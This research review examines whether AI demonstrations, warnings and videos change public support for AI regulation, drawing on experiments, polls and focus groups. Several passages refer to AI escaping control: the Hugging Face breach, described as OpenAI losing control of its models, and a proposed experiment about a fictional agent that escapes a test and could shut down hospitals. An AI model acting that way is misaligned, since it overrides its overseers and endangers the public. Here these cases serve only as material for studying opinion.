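A demonstration could therefore affect support for rules by two routes. On the risk route, viewers come to see AI as more dangerous and want more protection. On the benefit route, they come to see it as more useful and become less willing to restrict it. With every change in standard deviations, a simple version is

change in support = (r × change in perceived risk) + (b × change in perceived benefit)

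where r is the effect of perceived risk on support and b is the effect of perceived benefit. The studies above suggest that r is positive, if it is causal at all. If b is negative, a clip that both frightens and impresses works against itself. Take r as 0.59 and, purely for illustration, b as −0.2. A clip that raises perceived risk by 0.2 and perceived benefit by 0.3 would then raise support by 0.12 − 0.06 = 0.06, half of what the fear would have achieved alone.

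The affect heuristic links the routes. If admiration for a product improves someone's general feeling about AI, their perceived risk may fall, and their support for rules may fall with it, even when b is zero. The model leaves out trust. News that a company lost control of its system could make people want rules by lowering their trust in the company, regardless of how it affects their estimate of the danger.

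An American survey from May 2021 casts doubt on the idea that the benefits people expect from AI shape their support for regulating it. *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O’Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2023) reports the answers of 3,524 adults who were asked whether AI would benefit them and society, and whether they supported using it, managing it carefully and having the government regulate it. The study used a structural equation model, which estimates several relationships at once along paths specified in advance. People who expected more benefit were much more supportive of using AI, but expected benefit had far less influence on their views about managing or regulating it.

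Views on regulation depended more on general values, such as individualism and scepticism about technology. When the researchers removed the influence of these values from the model, the share of variation it accounted for fell from 20% to 8% for regulation, but only from 47% to 46% for use. City dwellers and people with higher incomes expected more personal benefit from AI, and were also more likely to want it regulated. The researchers also surveyed 425 master's students who had just taken a graduate AI course. On five-point scales, the students scored more than a point higher than the public on support for using AI, but almost the same on support for government regulation.

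This is hard to reconcile with the other results. If the German link between benefit and risk (−0.64) and the American link between risk and support for bans (0.59) were both causal, a rise of one standard deviation in perceived benefit would lower support for bans by about 0.38. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues did not measure the perceived risk of AI, so their estimate for benefit should include any such effect. They may have removed some of it by controlling for scepticism about technology, which they measured partly by asking whether technology has become "dangerous and unmanageable". The kind of rule probably matters as well. Someone who enjoys AI has a reason to oppose a ban, which takes a useful product away, but little reason to oppose a testing requirement, which leaves it on the market.

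More recent polling suggests that support for regulation is partly related to how beneficial people expect AI to be. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) asked 1,330 American adults in February and March what impact AI would have on the country, and whether the government had done too little, too much or the right amount to regulate it. The figures are percentages of each group.

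| Expected impact of AI | Too little regulation | About right | Too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 43 | 53 | 4 |
| Somewhat positive | 47 | 46 | 8 |
| Equally positive and negative | 57 | 36 | 6 |
| Somewhat negative | 79 | 14 | 6 |
| Very negative | 83 | 5 | 12 |

Optimists were much less likely than pessimists to want the government to do more. Only 84 people expected a very positive impact, so the estimate in the top row is imprecise, but the 40-point gap is too large to be due to sampling error. The gap can't be attributed to perceived benefit alone, because "positive impact" combines high benefits with low risks, and some optimists may see little danger. Most optimists who didn't want more regulation were content with the present amount, and the most pessimistic group was the most likely to say there was too much.

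Regular use makes even less difference than optimism. In the centre's June and July follow-up, *Artificial Intelligence* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026), 63% of heavy users said the government had done too little, compared with 71% of people who had not used AI in the past month, a gap that sampling error alone could produce. Heavy users were more likely than non-users to expect a positive impact (29% against 9%), but less likely to say the government had done too much (6% against 13%).

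Many people evidently like AI and also want it regulated, but polls can hide this by making them choose between the two. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 59% of Americans want strict regulation because of AI's potential risks, while 25% want minimal regulation to promote innovation. The question pairs strict rules with risk and light rules with benefit, so neither answer fits a respondent who is equally impressed and alarmed. An impressive demonstration might make such a person less supportive of a ban, or of going further than current law, without changing their support for basic safety testing.

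## What do experiments find when people read alarming or favourable messages about AI?

Alarming messages usually make people think worse of AI. They raise support for regulating it much less, and in one experiment on job losses they didn't raise it at all. Favourable messages lower that support slightly or not at all. These findings come mostly from survey experiments in which participants read a short text. No known experiment has randomly assigned people to see a real viral demonstration and then asked them about AI rules.

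### Warnings of extinction

Some critics think that talk of AI wiping out humanity distracts people from harms it already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this idea in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI's existential risks. A second group read five about its immediate risks, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in style.

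The existential headlines led people to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. The increase was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In the third experiment, the researchers also asked the question on a ten-point scale, where the increase was 0.31, a smaller share of the scale. That increase was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The correction matters because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of 69 tests would probably reach the usual 5% threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

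Reading about extinction did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who read about extinction rated AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing immediate harm. In the second, they rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this difference narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in the third experiment. Even after reading about extinction, participants still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, treats this as evidence against the idea that extinction warnings distract individuals from present harms, but leaves open whether they divert regulators' attention and research money.

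To measure support for rules, Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants whether they would support a petition for responsible AI development, and in the second experiment they added questions about AI governance and policies. The main text of their article gives no results for either, so the article is evidence about concern, not about demand for regulation.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, used much longer material. They gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and large-scale harms, including a warning that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, participants judged AI's impact on society more negatively and had less confidence that testing could make AI systems safe. The Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are if there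 was a change than if there was none, was 147,324 for the impact on society and about 37 for safety testing. On whether AI would replace human workers, the evidence favoured little or no change.

The result on safety testing is less certain than its Bayes factor suggests. Participants answered the same question about AI's social impact before and after reading, but they answered different questions about safety testing, and the second set may have drawn gloomier answers. Another 718 people in the experiment read neutral explainers and answered the same questions, so comparing the two groups would have shown whether the change in questions had this effect. For the Doomsday packet, however, the researchers reported only the change from that group's earlier answers.

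If the loss of confidence is real, it could raise or lower support for rules. Someone who stops believing in safety tests might want a ban instead, or might decide that regulation is hopeless. Hou and colleagues didn't ask participants about this. Their main experiment, on the other 718 participants, compared texts that described AI systems as thinking and deciding with texts that described the same systems as mechanisms. The wording made little or no difference to people's views, so the claims in a text may matter more than how eerily lifelike it makes AI sound.

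Extinction may also be a poor subject for mobilising the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The researchers suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. However, they were arguing for a campaign strategy, and a ranking can't show whether the lowest message has no effect or only a smaller one. Prior knowledge also seems to matter. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that, after the Harvard talk, estimates of existential risk rose less among people who already knew more about the subject (correlation −0.38).

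### Good news, bad news and regulation

In May 2024, an experiment with about 3,000 Americans measured support for regulation directly. One group read a mock news article of about 400 words on how AI would improve health care, work, public safety and education. Another read a parallel article on how AI would make them worse. A control group read only a one-sentence definition of AI. On seven-point scales, the article on risks lowered people's expectations of AI's effects on their lives by 0.80 points and raised the importance they gave to federal regulation by 0.21. The article on benefits raised expectations by 0.40 points but did not significantly reduce support for regulation, as the researchers had predicted it would. That agrees with the 2021 survey by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, in which expecting benefits from AI had little relation to opposing its regulation.

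These figures may be distorted because the survey ended early for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article to read, so it kept the kind of hurried respondents that the other two groups lost. If patient readers tend to favour regulation more than hurried ones, the comparison would exaggerate the effect of the article on risks and could hide a small drop caused by the article on benefits.

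In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) found weak signs that good news about AI lowers support for regulation. They surveyed 2,142 Americans in 2025. Some participants read a paragraph saying that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by much more alongside other policies. Others read that adding AI to every Google search would consume as much electricity as Ireland. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated their views on scales from −100 to 100.

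The favourable text moved beliefs about AI's effect on the environment 20.5 points in a positive direction, and the unfavourable one moved them 29.4 points in a negative direction. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies changed much less, rising 5.4 points after the unfavourable text and falling 4.2 after the favourable one. The fall was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.069), although the paper's abstract presents it as a finding. Both tests were one-sided, meaning that they counted only changes in the direction the researchers had predicted. This is legitimate because the researchers registered their predictions in advance, but it is lenient. A two-sided test would roughly double the p-values, to about 0.14 for the fall and 0.054 for the rise, and neither would then be significant at the 5% level.

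The favourable text much more clearly raised support for government subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling, by 15.4 points. Participants had just read about saving energy in buildings, so this policy closely matched the text. A product showcase might similarly do more to raise support for publicly funding a technology than to reduce support for regulating it.

Both the favourable and the unfavourable text also made people rate themselves as slightly less informed about AI and the environment. Brodeur and colleagues suspect that participants had not previously tried to reconcile AI's energy use with the energy it might save. Reading a single paragraph apparently made the subject feel less familiar, so information about AI does not necessarily make it feel less novel.

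### Messages that frighten and reassure at once

Real demonstrations often impress and alarm the same viewer, but few experiments use mixed messages. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues used one in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Participants read either no statement or a fictitious politician's statement about the economic effects of automation and AI. The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, the pessimistic one predicted worse conditions and fewer jobs, and the balanced one combined the two and called the future uncertain.

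In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on these issues. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6, and the balanced one raised it by 4.0. The effect of the balanced statement is almost exactly the sum of the other two (6.7 − 2.6 = 4.1), as we would expect if fear and admiration affect support separately and partly cancel out. Each estimate has a margin of error of about two points, so the close match may be luck. Still, the worrying half of the balanced statement clearly had the larger effect.

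"Intervention" can include help for AI as well as limits on it. When participants chose specific policies, the results were less consistent. All three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for constraints on large technology companies, though the evidence for this was borderline. Perhaps being asked to think about AI was enough to raise support. The statements also contained promises. For example, the pessimistic politician promised to protect workers from automation, so some participants may have been responding to an attractive proposal as much as to the bad news.

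The pessimistic and optimistic statements each had more influence on people whose existing beliefs about AI they contradicted. A frightening clip might therefore affect enthusiasts more than people who already fear AI. However, wanting intervention didn't make people more active. The pessimistic statement did not increase their willingness to sign a petition on the subject, and the other two reduced it by about three points.

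### Worry about jobs without new demands

An experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, summarised in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), shows the clearest gap between concern and support. In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or to one of three texts. The texts described experts' predictions that AI could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, with a different predicted date in each (2026, 2030 or 2060). Taken together, the texts increased concern about unemployment caused by technology but did not change support for limiting automation, funding retraining or introducing a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone.

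Making the threat seem closer didn't make people worry more either. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the prediction for 2060 was the only one that significantly raised worry about job loss by itself. Menon and Zhang think people may have found it more believable than a forecast of upheaval within two years. If so, a warning can be less effective when it is too dramatic.

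Of the policies in this experiment, only limits on automation resemble safety regulation. Retraining and a basic income help people after they lose their jobs, and views on them probably depend on long-standing opinions about welfare. People newly worried about AI might have been more willing to support a rule aimed at AI itself.

### The Hugging Face breach as a message

People might find a real event easier to believe. The research firm Engagious had a chance to explore this in the summer of 2026, when it ran two rounds of dial tests, in which focus group members turn a dial to register their reaction to a message moment by moment. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

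In the first round, on July 28 and 29, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Participants nevertheless supported all six of the policies that the firm proposed, whether or not they feared a catastrophe:

- testing of AI systems for risks by the US Department of Energy
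- compulsory reporting of worrying incidents by AI companies
- a "kill switch" for turning AI off in a crisis
- stronger export controls on AI chips
- freedom for states to pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing
- more say for citizens over data centres

For the second round, on August 13 and 20, the firm replaced the executives' warnings with an account of OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the breach, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed plausible to them, as one would expect after an event with high signal value. Their unfamiliarity with the breach also suggests that an incident can be important news to safety campaigners without reaching much of the public.

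The tests are much weaker evidence about support for rules. Participants already backed the six policies in the first round in July, before the script mentioned the breach, so the breach can't have been necessary for that support. Support may also have been too high already to rise much. The July groups wanted policies without being especially worried, which is, if anything, the reverse of Menon and Zhang's finding that participants became more worried but didn't want new policies.

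Even the effect on plausibility is uncertain. Focus groups are small, and Engagious gives neither the number of participants nor their dial scores. The memo mentions no control group that heard the August script without the breach. The firm had also changed other parts of the script. The claim that AI makes people dumber had been poorly received because users didn't think it applied to them, so the firm argued instead that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. It also acknowledged that AI risk sounds like Hollywood science fiction. Either change could have made participants more receptive to what followed. A survey experiment could isolate the effect of the breach by randomly assigning people a script with either the breach or the executives' warnings and keeping the rest the same.

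Engagious was looking for a persuasive case for safety rules, and its recommended script moves from present problems to the breach, then to future catastrophe and finally to the six policies. People who support a policy at the end of this script have heard a long argument for it, unlike someone who comes across a clip on a phone. Engagious also tested an optimistic script and reports that participants disbelieved many of its claims about health, food and the economy, but a different case against regulation might have done better.

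The participants' reservations help explain why fear may not turn into demand for rules. An incident can convince them that AI is dangerous without convincing them that the government can do anything about it. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly, and they preferred specific measures to "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, though most of these men favoured a binding international agreement. Some liberals expected companies to break the rules or the government to enforce them badly.

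### The nearest thing to a demonstration

One experiment randomised a display of what AI can do. In their review of earlier research, Battiston and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Anelli and colleagues showed workers videos of language models performing the workers' most frequent core task. The videos affected support for policies that restrict technology, such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but not support for ordinary redistribution. The review doesn't give the direction of the effect, so we can't tell from this result whether displays of ability make people want more regulation or less.

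The researchers also matched each of those videos to the viewer's occupation, which made the threat personal. A typical viral clip shows everyone the same thing. The Seedance rooftop fight, for example, was obviously relevant to the work of screenwriters and stunt performers but not to that of most other viewers.

For another trial, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, Bottan and Preuss (2026) registered a plan to show 1,500 people one of three educational videos. One explains how technology can replace workers, another how it can make them more productive, and a control video covers an unrelated idea in economics. The outcomes include an index of support for AI-specific regulation. The registry entry, last updated in June 2026, contains no results. The trial will test the effect of an economic explanation rather than the shock of seeing a new ability.

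### How much concern becomes support, and for how long?

Two of the experiments measured both beliefs about AI and support for regulating it. They used different scales, but dividing each change by the length of its scale makes the results roughly comparable.

| What people read | Change in beliefs about AI's effects | Change in support for regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Mock article on AI's risks | 13% of the scale, more negative | +3.5% |
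| Mock article on AI's benefits | 7%, more positive | no significant change |
| AI's energy use (Brodeur and colleagues) | 15%, more negative | +2.7% |
| AI's energy savings (Brodeur and colleagues) | 10%, more positive | −2.1%, not significant |

The two unfavourable texts changed beliefs about four to five times as much as they changed support. Some of this gap probably arises because the belief questions were closer to what the texts said. A person who has just read that AI could use as much electricity as Ireland, and is then asked how AI affects the environment, may repeat the text. Deciding that companies need stricter rules takes a further step that wasn't in the text. A ceiling effect is a less likely explanation in the energy experiment, where support in the control group averaged about 42 out of 100.

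The gap is a reason not to calculate the effect of a demonstration from survey correlations. Bullock and colleagues' data would imply that support for bans changes by about 0.6 points for each point of perceived risk, but the corresponding ratio in these two experiments is between 0.2 and 0.3. The comparison is rough, because beliefs about electricity use or health care differ from fears of extinction, and stricter regulation differs from a ban. But one would expect a smaller ratio in the experiments if part of the survey correlation came from people's temperament or politics. A belief formed over years may also influence someone's politics more than one picked up from a paragraph.

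The gap was narrower for the pessimistic politician's statement in the experiment by Battiston and colleagues. The statement raised the share of people who mentioned job losses in their arguments by 12.1 percentage points, a little less than twice its effect on demand for intervention. The politician also promised a remedy, which the mock article and the energy texts did not emphasise. A demonstration with a specific proposal might therefore change more minds about policy than one that only frightens people. None of these experiments tested this by adding a proposal to only some copies of a message.

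Researchers know almost nothing about how long the effects last. The changes in the table come from answers people gave in the same survey, soon after reading. Brodeur and colleagues left this question to future research, Hou and colleagues studied a single session, and Menon and Zhang's survey could not track each person's views over time. Effects might grow if people see the same message repeatedly, as they often do when something goes viral, or they might disappear within days. Researchers would need larger samples to find out. If the 5.4-point rise in support for environmental regulation had halved after a month, a follow-up survey of the same size would probably have missed it.

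## Do images and video move opinion more than plain text?

On the evidence so far, images and video move opinion only a little more than text does. Video makes people more confident that an event really happened, but it changes their views on policy only slightly more than a written account of the same event. Most experiments on AI messages used text, and research on other subjects gives limited support to the idea that they greatly underestimate the effect of video.

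Vividness is how concrete, emotional and easy to picture a message is, apart from the facts it contains. Researchers can isolate its effect only by keeping the facts the same. *Paper Summary* describes ten surveys, each of 50 people, that tested real media items about AI and human extinction. Awareness of the risk rose more after videos than after articles, by 4.8% on average. But the items differed in content as well as format, so the videos may have contained better arguments.

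### Pictures of friendly and menacing AI

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports a March 2020 survey of a nationally representative sample of 1,936 American adults. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI. Some also read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, some that it could disrupt lives and end humanity, and some both statements. The researchers separately randomised whether participants saw pictures of Amazon's smart speaker and the Siri logo, two personal robots, film villains including the Terminator, or no picture.

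Participants then said how much they supported developing AI, publicly funding research on it, and banning it altogether. The researchers reversed the scores for the ban question and averaged all three into a score from 0 to 4, with higher scores meaning more support for AI.

The pictures made no significant difference by themselves (p = 0.25). People who read only the hopeful statement averaged 2.59 and those who read only the frightening one averaged 2.41, a gap of 0.17 standard deviations. Neither average differed significantly from the mean score of 2.50 among people who read no statement.

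Pictures mattered in combination with text. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who read the hopeful statement beside the speaker and the Siri logo, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who read the frightening statement beside the film villains. That gap of about half a point reflects the text and the pictures together, and it probably exaggerates the true difference because it compares the two most extreme of 16 groups, each with only about 120 people.

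Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people may not have known what to conclude from the pictures alone. If so, the caption on a viral clip could matter as much as the footage. The experiment is weaker evidence about safety regulation, because the score mixes support for a ban with enthusiasm for research funding, and the survey had no questions about milder rules such as compulsory testing.

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter investigated whether science fiction turns people against autonomous weapons. They write in Good Authority that they asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular films and series they had seen, including several about killer robots. Half the sample answered this question before the ones on autonomous weapons, so that they would already have science fiction in mind, and half answered it afterwards. The researchers also tested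 the effect of calling the weapons "killer robots".

Neither the reminder nor the label had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and the reminder strengthened opposition among the most avid fans. The films may not have caused the fans' opposition, since people who already worry about intelligent machines may enjoy stories about them. Recalling a film's title is a much weaker experience than watching *Slaughterbots*, so the lack of an overall effect doesn't show that such a film would fail to persuade a general audience.

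### The same message on screen and on the page

Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021), in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, compared the two formats much more directly. Their two experiments, with 7,609 American participants in total, used 48 political advertisements on subjects such as climate change and the minimum wage, and 24 popular YouTube clips about Covid-19. For each message, a participant either watched the video, read a transcript that also described the important images, or saw nothing. The figures below are in standard deviations.

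| Outcome | Text compared with nothing | Video compared with text |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the event happened, advertisements | not measured | +0.26 |
| Belief that the event happened, Covid-19 clips | not measured | +0.28 |
| Agreement with the message, advertisements | +0.07 | +0.08 |
| Agreement with the message, Covid-19 clips | +0.14 | +0.11 |
| Importance of the issue, advertisements | +0.11 | +0.04 |

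Watching an advertisement as a video raised agreement by about 0.15 standard deviations, roughly twice as much as reading its transcript, which had a very small effect. Video added even less to the importance people gave an issue.

*Let's Get Reel*, an experiment on foreign policy attitudes, found no advantage for video over a detailed text. The paper first appeared in July 2026 as *The Promise of AI-Generated Video Designs for Survey Experiments in International Relations* and took its shorter title in a September revision. The researchers' preregistered prediction was that an AI-generated video would produce the strongest emotions and the largest changes in policy preferences, but its effects were statistically indistinguishable from those of a long plain text and marginally weaker than those of a long text with AI-generated images. All three did better than a short text on every measure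 except attentiveness. Length and detail apparently mattered more than moving pictures, so a full written account of OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face might affect people about as much as a film of it would.

Harris and Lin-Greenberg (2024), in *Is a Picture Worth 280 Characters?*, also found little difference between formats when they showed people the same words either as plain text or as a realistic image of a presidential tweet, a leaked intelligence report or a newspaper article. By contrast, Powell, Boomgaarden and colleagues, in *A Clearer Picture*, found that images from war news, shown alone, influenced opinions and intentions more than text did. But a photograph and a paragraph about a war rarely contain the same information. A video and its transcript allow a closer comparison.

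Older research on vividness gives somewhat larger estimates. Blondé and Girandola (2016), in *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, combined 43 experiments with 7,575 participants. Each compared a vivid message, using photographs, personal stories or concrete words, with a duller version that might use statistics or abstract language. The vivid versions moved attitudes 0.31 standard deviations further towards the message's position, and intentions 0.39 further. Without the outlying studies, these differences fell to 0.17 and 0.22.

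Even the lower figures may be too high. Blondé and Girandola had to leave out studies that reported a non-significant result without the numbers behind it, and those studies probably found weak effects. The remaining results were also lopsided, as one would expect if small studies with disappointing results tend to go unpublished. A test for this pattern narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07 for attitudes and 0.09 for intentions), so Blondé and Girandola considered the problem unlikely. About four-fifths of the experiments used students, and most concerned products or health, on which people may hold weaker opinions than on politics.

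The effects also varied widely between experiments, and some were negative. In a 1993 experiment by Frey and Eagly, a concrete editorial persuaded people less than an abstract one, perhaps because the striking details distracted them from the argument. Vividness changed attitudes more for positive topics, such as an attractive product, than for negative ones, such as a disease. Product showcases might therefore gain more from striking footage than warnings would, although the positive and negative topics differed in other ways.

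People may also overrate vivid messages. Blondé and Girandola describe two earlier experiments in which participants judged a vivid message more persuasive, though it did not change attitudes more. The same mistake could lead campaigners, and the companies they criticise, to expect too much from a viral clip.

### Believing a clip and agreeing with it

One of the videos in Wittenberg and colleagues' study shows Senator Bernie Sanders calling for free tuition at public colleges. The footage is strong evidence that Sanders said this, but no evidence that free tuition is a good policy. This helps explain why video had a much larger effect on whether people believed the speaker had said something than on whether they agreed with it. Across all 72 messages, video's largest advantage over text in persuasion was smaller than its smallest advantage in belief.

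People can also be influenced by something they doubt. In *Beyond Credibility*, an experiment with 802 people, participants gave low credibility ratings to a deepfake of a politician and to a cruder edited video. Both still left them with a false impression, and the deepfake worsened their opinion of the politician.

Whether viewers believe what they see matters more for an AI demonstration than for a political speech, because a machine's ability to do something dangerous is part of the case for regulating it. But before wanting a new rule, a viewer must believe that the footage is genuine, that the system has the ability it appears to have, that the ability is dangerous, and that a rule could reduce the danger. Video mainly helps with the first. For the clip of Brad Pitt and Tom Cruise fighting on a rooftop, viewers had to believe that Seedance made it from a two-line prompt, not that the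 fight really happened. The clip itself couldn't prove how it was made, and Aron Peterson disputed the claim about the prompt.

Realistic images can make people suspicious. Harris and Lin-Greenberg found that people were more likely to doubt the leaked intelligence report when they saw it as a realistic document than when they read it as plain text, and the result held in a new sample. The researchers suspected that the document looked wrong because they had omitted its classification markings. Wittenberg and colleagues used genuine clips in 2021, before convincing AI video was common. Video may have less of an advantage if viewers now assume that any surprising footage could be fake.

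### What laboratory studies leave out

Wittenberg and colleagues asked people to watch a video or read a transcript, and excluded anyone who failed a check that they had watched and listened to a test clip. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Gizmodo (reprinted by MIT News) that video may catch the eye more often in a news feed, and so reach more people, without being more persuasive in itself.

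The effect on the public depends on both reach and persuasion:

average effect = share of people who take in the message × effect on each of them

Suppose that 3% of people who come across a written account in a feed read it, while 30% of those who come across a clip watch it. If the effects match those found for political advertisements, the text would move average opinion by 0.03 × 0.07 ≈ 0.002 standard deviations and the video by 0.30 × 0.15 = 0.045. Video's advantage would grow from about twofold to about twentyfold, although the average change would still be tiny. The viewing shares are invented, but they illustrate how video's relative advantage could be much larger in a feed than in a laboratory.

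People also choose what to watch. Those who stop for an AI clip probably already find AI exciting or worrying, so their reactions may differ from those of a random sample. A clip could reach millions and change few minds if most viewers already want regulation, though the experiment by Battiston and colleagues suggests that a frightening clip could change more if viewers are mostly enthusiasts.

A friend who shares a clip usually adds a comment. Results from Bingaman and colleagues suggest that such comments could affect how people interpret the images. The same footage might seem threatening with the comment "we'll all be out of work" but exciting with "now anyone can make a film". Survey experiments rarely include comments from someone the participant knows and trusts.

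Repeated viewing could strengthen or weaken a clip's effect on opinion. Blondé and Girandola found larger effects in experiments whose participants remembered more of the message, though only eight studies of attitudes had measured recall. Seeing a clip many times should make it easier to remember, but it should also make the ability it shows feel more ordinary.

The most serious omission from these studies may be the surprise of seeing a new ability for the first time. Americans had known the Terminator for decades when Bingaman and colleagues showed them his picture, and the political advertisements concerned familiar disputes. A demonstration can show viewers something they thought no machine could do, so the weak effects of vividness don't rule out a strong effect of surprise. Surprise also differs from what risk researchers call novelty, since an ability can astonish the public even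 if specialists understand it well.

### An experiment to separate dread, novelty and vividness

Researchers could separate the effects of dread, novelty and vividness by varying each one independently. Suppose every participant learns about a fictional AI agent that escapes from a test. To vary dread, researchers tell half the participants that the agent's developers could easily stop it and that it could do little damage, and tell the other half that nobody could stop it and that it could have shut down hospitals. To vary novelty, they tell half of each group that specialists have understood such failures for years, and the other half that the failure is new and nobody can explain it. To vary vividness, they show half of each resulting group a video and give the other half a transcript that describes the images.

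This produces 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of the story. A ninth group would watch something unrelated, to show whether any version changes opinion. The researchers should repeat the design with several incidents, so that the result doesn't depend on one script. They should also tell participants afterwards that the incidents were fictional.

Researchers would also need to check that each change affected only the intended quality. Telling people that nobody understands a failure may also make it feel uncontrollable, which would raise dread along with novelty. Participants would then report whether they believed the story, how risky AI seemed, which specific rules they supported, and where they ranked AI among other issues. Inviting them to sign a real petition would measure action, and a second survey a month later would show whether any effects lasted.

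Wittenberg and colleagues found that video changed agreement by about 0.1 standard deviations more than text. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small at the usual 5% threshold, the experiment would need about 3,100 people across the eight versions. The same sample could be used for all three comparisons, because each one includes every participant. Testing whether video has a larger effect when the story is more dreadful would take about 12,500 people, if the two effects also differed by 0.1 standard deviations.

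A fictional incident still couldn't reproduce the surprise of a real breakthrough. To study that surprise, researchers would need an AI company to let them show a clip of an unreleased ability to a random half of a survey panel before the public saw it. They would also have to finish the main comparison before the launch, because the control group would soon see the clip too.

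## How does a demonstration grow into wider public alarm, or fail to?

Most people hear about an AI demonstration from journalists, campaigners, companies or friends, who choose what to pass on and say what it means. Their choices can turn a small event into a national worry or leave a serious one unnoticed. Researchers can describe this process in detail afterward, but they can't yet predict which demonstrations will cause alarm.

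### From an event to its ripples

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) sought to explain why some events that technical experts considered minor set off enormous public reactions. It compared society to a stereo receiver that makes some signals louder and others quieter. Social amplification of risk is the process by which media, experts, institutions and ordinary people strengthen or weaken (also called attenuate) the public response to a hazard.

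The process starts with an event, such as an accident, a discovery or Ruairi Robinson's posting of the Seedance rooftop clip. News of the event reaches "amplification stations", the people and institutions that select part of the information, reinterpret it and pass it on. They include scientists, public agencies, news media, activist groups and networks of friends. Each can add an inference, a value judgment or a symbol to the facts. For example, the screenwriter Rhett Reese inferred from the clip's quality that he had reason to be scared, and headlines about a shaken Hollywood made the clip a symbol of an industry under threat.

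In the framework, four features of coverage affect how people react. Heavy coverage can raise concern even when it is balanced, because repetition keeps attention on one hazard and reminds people of earlier failures. Dispute among experts makes people doubt that anyone understands the hazard, which increases concern if they already fear it. Dramatisation makes an event easier to remember and imagine. Symbolism adds associations, as when people call a waste site a "dump". The rooftop clip had all four features. It drew millions of views, Aron Peterson disputed how Robinson had made it, it showed a fistfight, and the fighters were two of the most famous men in film.

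People then respond to what they have heard, relying on mental shortcuts, their own values and cues from their social groups, which may already be in conflict over the technology. They also consider the event's signal value, and may start to avoid a product or place that has acquired a bad image. Some go on to protest or demand new rules. The most visible response to the rooftop clip was the Motion Picture Association's copyright demand to ByteDance.

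The effects of an event can also spread to firms and technologies that had nothing to do with it. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, rival French producers celebrated at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese then fell by more than 25%, regardless of who made it. A later review, *The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022), describes British workshops on machines and other methods for removing carbon dioxide from the air. Participants distrusted assurances about these methods because of fracking, a controversial way of extracting gas, about which "they told us it was safe".

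Alarm over the rooftop clip might have spread in a similar way and made people distrust medical or financial AI. But the reported reaction stayed close to the film industry, parts of which soon warmed to Seedance. The clip caused strong alarm about copyright and creative work, which apparently did not extend much to safety regulation.

Burns, Slovic and colleagues (1993), in *Incorporating Structural Models Into Research on the Social Amplification of Risk*, tested part of the sequence on 108 real events, including vaccine injuries, plane crashes and chemical spills. They counted the news stories that followed each event. Students read a summary of each event and rated how much it worried them and how willing they would be to act, and panels of specialists judged its political and economic impact. With other factors held constant, events one standard deviation higher on public response, as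 measured by the students' ratings, were 0.50 standard deviations higher on impact, compared with 0.32 for media coverage.

The number of casualties had no detectable direct effect on the students' response. They responded more strongly when an event exposed many people or a large area to harm, when similar harm seemed likely in the future, and when the people in charge seemed incompetent. If this applies to AI, OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face had more potential to cause alarm than the rooftop clip, because OpenAI lost control of its models while Seedance worked as intended.

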